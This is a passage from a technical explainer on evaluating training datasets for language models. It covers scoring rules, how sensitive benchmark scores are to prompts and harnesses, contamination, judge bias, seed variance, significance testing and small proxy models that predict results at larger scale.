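Text scoring also needs a rule for answers of different lengths. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum of negative numbers, and each extra token usually lowers it. Suppose a model gives these values to two options:

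| Option | Log-probability | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | −6 | 3 | −2 |
| Long answer | −7 | 7 | −1 |

The harness picks the short answer if it uses the raw score, because −6 is higher than −7, but the long answer if it uses the per-token score, because −1 is higher than −2. If the long answer is correct, the model gets the question wrong under the raw score and right under the per-token score.

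Many harnesses divide by the number of characters instead, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer and so treats models with different tokenizers alike. But this can have side effects. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, for example, it slightly favours "yes" because the word has one more letter than "no".

Another method corrects for how common the wording of an answer is:

$$\text{score}(a) = \ln P(a \mid q) - \ln P(a \mid u)$$

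Here $a$ is the answer, $q$ is the prompt with the question, and $u$ is just the word "Answer:". Suppose the short answer has a log-probability of −7 without the question and the long answer has −12. The question then raises the short answer's log-probability by 1 and the long answer's by 5, so the harness picks the long one. This helps when a correct option uses unusual words, such as "whirlpool bath" rather than "bathtub".

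OLMES uses this correction for three benchmarks, divides the score by the answer's length in characters for five, and uses the raw score for two. In tests on 15 models, these fixed choices usually gave a score within a point of the model's best score under any of the rules. For these benchmarks, the choice between scoring the answer's text and scoring its letter matters much more than the length correction.

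### How far scores move when only the test changes

*SafetyRepro* measures how much evaluation settings affect tests of truthfulness and bias. Li and colleagues took three open assistants from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in compressed versions that fit on consumer hardware. They varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the writing, and whether the harness scored free text or probabilities. This gave 48 valid set-ups for each of four benchmarks. They included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and BBQ, whose questions tempt a model to answer from a social stereotype. The questions stayed the same throughout, with just under 300 per benchmark. The table gives each model's lowest and highest score:

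| Model | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0–69.3% | 33.1–86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3–69.5% | 39.9–76.4% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 36.9–73.2% | 34.2–84.0% |

Qwen's TruthfulQA score changed by as much as 46.8 points when the only difference was whether the evaluation used free text or probabilities. Some scores may be low because the search pattern failed to extract an answer. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, it found an answer in only 48% of cases in the worst of the set-ups that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

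The rankings also changed, even though all three models had the same settings in each set-up. The models ranked in five of the six possible orders on TruthfulQA, four on BBQ, and all six on XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests. In the least stable pair on TruthfulQA, one model won in 23 of the 48 set-ups. In the least stable pair on BBQ, one model won in 21.

Part of this instability came from mixing two ways of scoring. The TruthfulQA ranking never changed across the 12 set-ups that used probabilities. But in one pair of models, the model that won less often still came out ahead in 13 of the 36 free-text set-ups.

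The three models' average BBQ scores also differed by only about three points, and a score based on 292 questions has a standard error of nearly three points, so some reversals are unsurprising. Two models that differ in a single training dataset will often have scores at least as close. Using larger models may not solve the problem. In a smaller set of tests on versions with 32 and 34 billion parameters, scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ varied about as much as they did for the smaller models, though scores on the other benchmarks varied much less.

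A tiny change to the prompt can have a large effect on a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separated the worked examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B, all from 2024. They could put any of the three models first by choosing the character. On a test of common sense, a 70-billion-parameter Llama's score varied more than the smaller version's, with a gap of 40 points compared with 29.

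These gaps are between the best and worst of 30 attempts. GPT-4o, for example, scored 78.6% with one character and 33.0% with another, but averaged 69.3% across all of them. An ordinary line break was among the best separators, so a harness that always uses line breaks avoids the worst cases. Still, the choice of separator, which few papers would mention, changed scores much more than removing a whole source usually did in the *Pretrainer's Guide*.

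Inference software has smaller but still important effects. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three assistants of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using five inference programs. They kept the hardware and the prompts' content the same. In the strictest setting, each model also always chose its most probable next token, which removes deliberate randomness. They measured how much each program's scores differed from those of a baseline program.

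For a small Llama model, the average shift across 14 metrics was 5.5 points with the program Ollama and 4.9 with LangChain. For Gemma, no program shifted the average by more than about one point. With vLLM, Qwen's average shift was 2.5 points, while Llama and Gemma barely changed. The programs differ in how they format conversations, split text into tokens and do the arithmetic. Ollama also uses a converted copy of the model's parameters, so part of its effect may come from the conversion.

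The average also hides many changes to individual answers, because those that go from right to wrong offset those that go from wrong to right. Across all the generation settings, up to 40% of the Llama model's TruthfulQA answers changed between correct and incorrect. Masoudian and colleagues compared each program with the baseline and focused on shifts in scores, not on changes in the models' ranking. But the shifts differed between models, so changing the software could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

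Two tests can also differ when they use the same benchmark and main settings. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA with nominally identical settings in three evaluation packages. It scored 46.0% in the lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in Stanford's HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. The packages presented and scored the answer options differently, and may have drawn different samples of questions. A researcher comparing two datasets should therefore test every model with the same package and inference program, and record the versions of both.

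### Why a repeatable test can still mislead

A shared harness makes a comparison repeatable, so another team with the same models and software should get nearly the same numbers. But the test is valid only if those numbers measure what the researcher says they measure, and a harness can't ensure this because a badly chosen test is just as repeatable as a good one.

In an example from their own work, Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, scored 72.4% on the easier ARC questions by text but 26.5% by letter, about what guessing would give. The low score was due to the format, since the model could answer many of the same questions by text. If letter scoring had been standard at the time, they write, they could plausibly have concluded that the Pile was worthless.

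A dataset can also raise a model's score by teaching it the format of the test. Suppose the Reddit data includes communities that post quizzes with four lettered options and the answer underneath. A model trained on these posts might do better on every letter-scored benchmark, even in subjects that the quizzes never covered. The improvement would be real, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned chemistry from Reddit. Biderman and colleagues report that some people exploited this effect by tuning their models to the separators in a particular version of the lm-evaluation-harness, because a popular leaderboard used that version.

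Contamination is a more direct problem. A dataset is contaminated if it contains the test questions, especially with their answers. People copy public benchmarks onto websites and discuss individual questions in forums, so a large web scrape can easily include them. If only the Reddit data contains them, the model trained with the Reddit data gets an unfair advantage. If the rest of the corpus contains them too, both models may score so highly that the test can't show a difference between them.

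Biderman and colleagues doubt that artificial bias tests, including those built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, reveal much about how a model behaves in use. For example, removing Reddit from the training data could reliably lower a model's preference for stereotyped sentences without changing how an assistant based on it treats a job applicant.

### Checks before believing a difference

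**Several prompt formats.** A researcher can run both models with several reasonable templates and report the difference under each. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) tested a family of diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. They scored each model on MBPP, a set of programming problems, with the standard markers around the code and again with more common ones. Most scores changed by only a few points and the overall results stayed much the same, but some close comparisons reversed. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the version trained on 100 billion tokens led the 50-billion version by 1.8 points under the standard format and trailed it by 1.2 under the other. For the smallest model, the gain from longer training was 0.6 points under one format and 5.6 under the other. With 500 problems, some of these differences could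 be due to chance, so neither format alone is enough to choose between the two 9-billion versions.

Some models tend to choose a particular letter or position in multiple-choice questions, whatever the answers say. If the correct answer is often A, a dataset that makes a model say "A" more often will seem to have taught it something. To test for this, a researcher can ask each four-option question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model that always chooses A will then be right exactly one time in four, the same as guessing would achieve on average. The models being compared should see the same answer orders, so that chance differences in shuffling don't affect the comparison.

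The usual way to search for contamination is to look in the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. The researcher can then score the matching and non-matching questions separately. Suppose adding Reddit raises a score by 3 points on 1,000 questions, and the search finds 100 of them in Reddit posts. If the score rose by 30 points on those 100 and not at all on the other 900, contamination probably explains the whole gain. The search can miss paraphrases and translations, and it can flag harmless matches such as famous quotations. It also requires access to the training data, which the developers of most commercial models don't give.

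**Held-out task formats.** If a dataset contains many multiple-choice questions, the researcher can test the same knowledge in a format the dataset lacks, such as short written answers. If a model improves only on multiple-choice questions, the gain probably comes from practice with the format. The researcher can also give every model the same practice before the test, as Longpre and colleagues did, or retrain without the suspect source, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

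**Rescoring a published model.** Before testing new models, a researcher can run the harness on a model whose scores are already public. Xue and colleagues did this for 18 published scores and found a median difference of about two points. Two of their scores on programming tests differed from the published ones by more than 13 points. In one case the original developers had generated and cleaned up the code differently, and in the other they had also used a different set of problems. A close match suggests that the harness works correctly, but the test itself could still be contaminated or unsuitable for the researcher's question.

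### When another model judges the answers

Much of this changes in a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A researcher might ask whether training on Reddit makes an assistant more likely to insult users or encourage a dangerous plan. There is often no single correct answer, so the harness lets the model write freely and passes the text to another language model, the judge, with instructions for rating it.

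Biderman and colleagues explain that evaluating language models is difficult because people can express the same idea in many ways. The best automatic tools for recognising when two answers mean the same thing are themselves language models, and the researchers note that using models as judges has known flaws. *SafetyRepro* did not use a judge, because variation in the judge would have been hard to separate from variation in the test.

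Using the same judge for both models can still bias the comparison if the judge's errors depend on the style of the text. For example, suppose that both models write harmful replies 2% of the time and that the judge catches all of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies in formal language and 10% of harmless replies in slang. If the model trained without Reddit always writes formally, the judge will flag about 6.9% of its replies. If the model trained with Reddit always writes in slang, the judge will flag about 11.8%. Reddit would appear to make the model more harmful, even though it changed only the style.

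To detect such errors, people should rate a random sample of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them. The researcher can then estimate the judge's error rate for each model separately. Human ratings are slow and can also be biased, so it helps to have several raters and clear instructions. The judge's version and instructions should stay fixed throughout the experiment, because changing either would change the test.

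It is better to sample many replies to each question and report how often a behaviour appears, because taking only the most probable reply can miss a behaviour that occurs one time in a hundred. Refusals, nonsense and unreadable answers need their own categories. Otherwise, a model may seem less biased just because it answers fewer questions. Masoudian and colleagues recommend reporting how often models follow the required format alongside their bias scores, since one of their bias measures combined the two.

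Some tests of misalignment give the model a fixed choice between a harmful and a harmless action, which removes the need for a judge. The harness can then score the options by probability, which also works for models that haven't yet had post-training. But the model's preference for certain answer letters and the wording of the options can again affect the result, and a model that picks the harmless action from a list may not produce that action when writing freely.

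## Separating a dataset's effect from chance

Suppose a model trained with Reddit data scores 62% on a bias benchmark and a model trained without it scores 60% under the same test settings. The two-point gap could be luck. Another pair of models trained from different seeds might score the same, and so might the original pair on different questions. To judge the gap, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary when the training data stays the same.

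In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained existing models to reason in Greek. Because accuracy wasn't improving, they built five more corpora over several weeks before checking how much scores varied by chance. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or training method they had been trying to explain.

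### What error bars cover

Papers on language models report two main kinds of error bar. One treats the test questions as a random sample from a larger pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ right-or-wrong questions as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The other is the standard deviation of the scores when researchers repeat the training run and use the same questions each time. Each leaves out something that the other includes:

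| Source of variation | Error bar from the questions | Spread between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | Covered | Omitted |
| Random sampling of the model's answers | Covered | Covered |
| Prompt wording | Omitted | Omitted |
| Initial parameters | Omitted | Covered |
| Order of the training data | Omitted | Covered if the order varies |
| Documents drawn from the corpus | Omitted | Covered if each run draws new ones |
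| Checkpoint tested | Omitted | Covered |

Even the standard error calculated from the questions can be too small. Miller's simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests often include several questions about the same passage. On one such test, DROP, correcting for this made the standard error three times as large. Paraphrases of the same question are not independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and its paraphrases as a single unit. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

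Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured both kinds of error on the same models. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial parameters. The last column below shows their 95% intervals converted to standard errors, so the two columns are comparable. All figures are in percentage points.

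| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, scored by letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, scored by text | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| ARC Challenge (the harder ARC questions) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

The choice of questions usually mattered more here than the seed. The seed mattered more in the Greek experiment, mainly because one of the three runs had gone badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this problem in pretraining. It compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable, but two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden loss spikes during training.

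Individual answers can change a lot between seeds even when average scores are stable. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between models trained with different seeds (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Scores on gender-bias tests also varied widely between seeds. The researchers suspect that the tests are unreliable, perhaps because they are small or have poor questions, and that the models' actual bias varies less than their scores do. Whatever its cause, the variation makes it harder to measure Reddit's effect on bias.

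Changing either the initial parameters or the data order may be enough to produce most of the variation between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which trained small models with five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added up as independent errors, the last figure would be about 0.0105. A single run is therefore unreliable even when the data order is fixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially between initialisations with the same data order, although HellaSwag scores were fairly stable.

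Results also vary with which documents are drawn for the training sample. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) redrew the samples for two random selection methods and found standard deviations of up to 0.56 points, about as large as those from changing the training seed.

Tests in which models write out their answers add their own variation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each. On mathematics competitions with only 30 or 40 questions, the same model's scores could have a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points.

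### Measuring signal and noise

Repeating training runs takes a lot of compute, so in *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure of chance variation that requires less. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders, and evaluated checkpoints throughout training. Scores fluctuated even within a single run, with accuracy on ARC Challenge spanning a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model.

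Across benchmarks, this late fluctuation correlated strongly with the other kinds of variation. Its $R^2$ was 0.82 with the variation between initialisations, 0.86 with the variation between data orders, and 0.95 with the fluctuation over a whole run. ($R^2$ is 1 when two quantities have a perfectly linear relationship.) Researchers can therefore identify noisy benchmarks from the checkpoints of a run they already have. But quantities can be correlated and still differ in size, so the spread between checkpoints can't simply replace the spread between seeds in a significance test.

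Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation of one model's last $n$ checkpoint scores, divided by their mean:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar m}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(m_1-\bar m)^2 + \dots + (m_n-\bar m)^2}{n-1}$$

Signal is the largest gap between the final scores of any two models in a group trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the group's mean score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}$$

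For example, suppose one model's last five checkpoints score 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the noise is 0.71/40, or about 0.018. If three models trained on different datasets finish at 38, 40 and 42, the signal is 4/40, or 0.10, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 5.7.

A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio depends on model size. For ARC Challenge, it was 9.4 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters but 2.3 at 13 billion. For Minerva MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 2.3 to 7.5. Heineman and colleagues found that when a benchmark had a higher ratio, small models' results on it more reliably predicted which dataset would perform better at a larger scale.

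The largest gap between scores in a group of models reflects noise as well as any real differences. If 25 equally good models varied only by chance, their best and worst scores would still differ by about four standard deviations on average. In a group of that size, a gap four times the standard deviation of the noise therefore doesn't show that any of the datasets had an effect.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

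Suppose the researcher trains three models with Reddit and three without, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{3}+\frac{2^2}{3}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With many runs, the gap would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors. But six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the researcher has to use the t distribution, which allows for this. With four degrees of freedom (six runs minus two estimated averages), the multiplier rises to 2.78, and the gap has to exceed about 4.5 points. More runs help in two ways, because they reduce both the standard error and the multiplier:

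| Runs per dataset | Standard error | Multiplier | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.78 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 2.31 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.10 | 1.9 |

The two-point gap from the Reddit example would not be statistically significant with three runs per dataset. Reddit could still have an effect, because the 95% confidence interval would run from −2.5 to 6.5 points. To argue that an effect is negligible, researchers should set limits beforehand on how large a negligible effect can be, then check that the whole interval lies within them. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses limits of this kind. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check the method for false positives.

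A real effect can also miss the threshold. If Reddit truly raised the score by 4.5 points, an experiment with three runs per dataset would miss it about half the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per dataset that would detect a true effect $\Delta$ with 90% probability, when the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

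This calculation gives 21 runs per dataset for a two-point effect and a standard deviation of 2 points. The study's standard deviation was 4.4 points, so it would have needed about 11 runs for its largest effect and 40 for a smaller one, but it lacked the resources for either.

Some effects are large enough to detect with far fewer runs. *ReScraper* (2026) trains five 400-million-parameter models on each of two cleaned web corpora. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The gap is more than five standard errors, and the worst model trained on the better corpus outscored the best model trained on the other.

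### What pairing by question gains

The choice of questions adds a separate error. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 60% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/1000}$, or about 1.5 points. If two models with scores near 60% answered different sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.2 points, and the gap would have to exceed 4.3 points to be significant at the 5% level.

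But both models answer the same questions, and they tend to get the same ones wrong. The researcher can therefore subtract their scores question by question, so that questions on which both succeed or both fail contribute no difference. If the models' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across the questions, the standard error becomes

$$SE_{\text{paired}} \approx 2.2\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error is about 1.5 points, so a gap of 3 points is large enough to distinguish from chance. Without pairing, the same precision would take twice as many questions. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that on most tests the paired standard error was close to that of one model's score, as it is here.

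If the models write their answers, averaging several answers to each question reduces noise further. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a typical pair of models that each solve about half of them, the gap between their scores must exceed 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Miller warns against reducing noise by making the answers less random, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make the score noisier.

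These calculations only show whether two particular models would also differ on questions outside the test. Wang argues that this is the proper standard, rather than variation between training seeds, because a bad seed can produce a model that is really worse. That makes sense for a company choosing between two finished models, but not for measuring a dataset's average effect. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, significant differences on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, were more common than expected by chance. If those models had also had different training data, a researcher might have attributed the differences to the data.

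Adding more questions can't solve this problem, because it doesn't add training runs. A general claim about Reddit's effect on bias has to account for the error from the questions and the error from the runs.

### Many datasets and many benchmarks

Suppose a researcher removes each of the Pile's nine domains in turn and tests the models on ten benchmarks, making 90 comparisons with the baseline. Even if no domain had any effect, about 4.5 of these comparisons would be significant at the 5% level on average. These false positives might also point in the same direction, because every comparison uses the same baseline. If the baseline runs happened to score low, removing any domain would seem to help.

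In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair showed a significant difference in 19% of the simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but comparisons that share models and questions are correlated. With real results from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of tests, and three did afterwards.

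The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It reduced the rate of false alarms in the simulation to 4.2%, but only very large effects may pass the stricter threshold. In the example with three runs per dataset, testing ten benchmarks would raise the gap needed for significance from 4.5 to about 9.1 points. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false positive, but loosens the threshold after each significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends it for exploratory work, where researchers can accept some false leads to avoid missing real effects.

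Whichever correction method researchers choose, they have to count every comparison they made, including those they don't report (*evalci*, 2026). Leaving out the failures makes the correction too weak.

A better way to keep the threshold low is to name one main outcome before training. A researcher asking whether Reddit data raises bias can choose one bias score and one test in advance, and treat everything else as exploratory. In a later experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos similarly registered their targets before training. One target was for how often a model obeyed a request to reason in English. That rate rose by 9.1 points, which they reported as a real gain that fell short of the target.

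Surprising results need to be checked with new training runs. The *Pretrainer's Guide* found that removing Wikipedia increased toxic output, but it made many comparisons with one run each, and the most striking of those results are likely to be partly due to luck. The fairest check is to train new models with and without Wikipedia and estimate the effect from those alone, because if the original run were included, its luck would affect the new estimate too.

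### Reducing the noise

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints requires only some extra testing. Heineman and colleagues found that doing this for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy on their 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. In Wang's example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the gap between two training runs was 1.7 standard errors when he used one checkpoint from each, and 3.5 when he averaged five. But averaging checkpoints can't correct for a seed that affected the whole run.

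Measuring the noise itself takes more checkpoints. On most benchmarks, five were enough for a rough estimate, but Heineman and colleagues needed 20 to estimate the standard deviation reliably to within 20%.

Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that using only the top 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points compared with the full test. Some of the noisy subjects may have bad questions. Ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Researchers should choose the subjects using other models, because picking those that best separate the datasets under study would exaggerate the difference. A smaller test also covers less, so the result may no longer describe MMLU as a whole.

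Adding questions to a benchmark reduces noise only up to a point, because it can't remove variation in training. In Heineman and colleagues' tests, the benefit on some benchmarks faded after about 1,000 questions. A machine-generated benchmark with more than 30,000 questions was noisier than 300 questions from the easier part of ARC.

A continuous score often helps more than a longer test. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, whereas the probability the model gives the correct answer can register smaller changes. When Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with this probability, measured in bits per byte to correct for answer length, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming problems in MBPP and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge. A small model may give a correct program more probability long before it can write one, so this measure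 can show progress that accuracy misses, but an improvement doesn't show that the model can do the task.

Researchers can also choose less noisy benchmarks. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which scores varied little between models trained on different random samples of the same dataset, rose steadily during training, and were above chance at the model size they used. There may be no such benchmark for bias, in which case researchers need more training runs.

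### When only one run per dataset is affordable

With one model per dataset, a paired test can show that the two models differ, but not how much two models trained on the same data would differ, so the researcher has to get that figure from another source. The standard deviations that Madaan and colleagues measured imply that two runs on the same data would differ by more than 0.6 points on HellaSwag only about one time in 20. The corresponding thresholds are 2.2 points for ARC Challenge and 6 for COPA. A three-point gap would therefore be convincing on HellaSwag but not on COPA, provided that the new models vary about as much as theirs did.

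It is safer to measure the variation on similar models. *ReScraper* repeated runs only at its smallest scale, which assumes that larger models are no noisier. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies whether training on artificial text before ordinary pretraining helps a model. Most of its results come from single runs, but the researchers trained three seeds with each method for the 3-billion-parameter configuration that mattered most to its conclusions. One effect, on how well the models reproduced text word for word, appeared in two seeds and reversed in the third, so the researchers based their explanation of it on its consistency across other tasks and data mixtures.

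Different experiments can partly replace repeated runs if they all test the same change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos still trusted only one effect on accuracy, a loss from adding examples without written reasoning, which they had seen across 15 separately trained models. A researcher with six training runs could use three different web corpora and train two models on each, one with Reddit and one without. If Reddit raised bias by a similar amount in all three pairs, chance would be a less likely explanation than it is for one pair, but three pairs would still give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

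## Using small training runs to predict large ones

Repeated small training runs can show how a dataset affects small models, but developers usually want to know how it affects a much larger one. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they compare the datasets on a small proxy model and train the target model on the best one.

Training a model takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. If $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, a proxy with a tenth of the target's parameters takes about a hundredth of the computation.

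Comparing datasets with small training runs is only useful if the dataset that produces the better small model also produces the better large one. This can fail for several reasons. A dataset may teach something that only larger models can learn. The test may be so hard for small models that their scores differ only by chance. The small run may use a scarce source once, while the large run repeats it many times. The training settings may also suit one dataset better than another.

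To measure how often small training runs correctly predict which dataset is best for a large model, developers have to train large models on all the candidates. They rarely did this. They usually trained one large model on the dataset that did best in the small runs and reported that it performed well, which doesn't show how large models trained on the other datasets would have performed.

### Twenty-five recipes at fourteen sizes

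In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the missing experiment for models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about a billion parameters. They trained each size on each of 25 data recipes, with three seeds for each combination. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 hours to train.

The recipes draw on public corpora such as Dolma, C4, FineWeb and DCLM, the corpus from DataComp-LM. Four recipes are versions of Dolma, one without code, one without code or mathematics, one without Reddit posts, and one without Flan (a collection of worked tasks). Others apply different quality filters or mix Dolma and DCLM in different proportions. The models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, and the largest trained on 100 billion tokens.

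The researchers tested the models on the ten multiple-choice benchmarks in OLMES, scoring answers by their text. For each pair of recipes, the true winner was the one with the higher average score across its three 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models pick the same winner:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

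Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pairs, $y_A$ is the target models' average score on recipe $A$, and $\hat y_A$ is the score the small models predict. The term in the sum is 1 if the two differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Guessing would average 50%.

When Magnusson and colleagues ranked the recipes by the average benchmark score of 150-million-parameter models, decision accuracy was about 80%. The 25 recipes make 300 pairs, so the ranking put about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Training each small model takes about 2% of the computation needed to train a target model, so testing all 25 recipes takes about half as much computation as one target run.

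Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation used, so each further improvement of the same size took several times more computation than the last. With the same amount of computation, decisions based on a complete run of a small model were about as accurate as those based on part of a run of a larger one.

Some of the apparent mistakes could be due to random variation in the target models. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation between 1-billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 points for some recipes, and averaging three runs doesn't remove all of that variation.

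### What 80% means for a single decision

Decision accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether the two recipes differ by a tenth of a point or several points. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) re-analysed the DataDecide results to see how much a developer could lose. If the small models ranked the worst of the 25 recipes first and put the other 24 in the right order, only 24 of the 300 pairs would be wrong. Decision accuracy would be 92%, higher than any of the 13 smaller sizes achieved, but a developer who trained on the top-ranked recipe would lose 7.6 points, the entire gap between the best and worst recipes.

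That is the worst case. In the actual rankings, the recipe that came first was within one point of the best for four of the 13 sizes. A high correlation between small and large models' scores gives little more assurance. The correlation was 0.977 for the 530-million-parameter models across all recipes and benchmarks, but it can be high simply because some benchmarks are easier than others for every model. It is safer to take the best few recipes from the small runs and compare them at a larger size.

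Dolma with and without Reddit is one of the 300 pairs, and probably one of the harder ones to predict. Two recipes that differ in one small source should produce more similar models, and small differences are the easiest to get wrong. The 80% average also covers pairs such as Dolma and DCLM, which differ in most of their text, so a 150-million-parameter model may be correct much less than 80% of the time on a single-source ablation.

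### Why some benchmarks predict better than others

Decision accuracy also varied widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. On the easier ARC questions, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better recipe with about 100,000 times less computation than a target run. On BoolQ, predictions from small models were hardly better than guessing, and the only useful predictions came from partly trained versions of the target models. On HellaSwag, decision accuracy began to rise only after the models were trained with a certain amount of computation.

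Signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread between models' scores with the fluctuation in a single model's score, explains much of why some benchmarks predict better than others. Heineman and colleagues calculated it for small DataDecide models and found a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, so it accounts for about 63% of the variation. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with decision accuracy. A benchmark can predict well because its scores barely vary between runs, as with MMLU, or because the recipes' scores are far apart, as with the easier ARC questions.

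Scoring small models by the probability they assign to the correct answer often raises the signal-to-noise ratio and can also improve predictions about larger models. Magnusson and colleagues used these probabilities to predict which recipe would give the target models higher accuracy. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, decision accuracy was above 80% with 0.01% of the target's computation, about enough to train a 10-million-parameter model. As the small models approached the target's size, ordinary accuracy became the better predictor.

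The combined probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this combined probability may show whether a model has seen text on the question's subject. If so, the small models' probabilities may indicate which dataset covers a subject, even when the models haven't learned to answer questions about it.

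Heineman and colleagues made a similar comparison using bits per byte, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer more probability. The table shows the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models with each measure:

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier questions | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
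| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |

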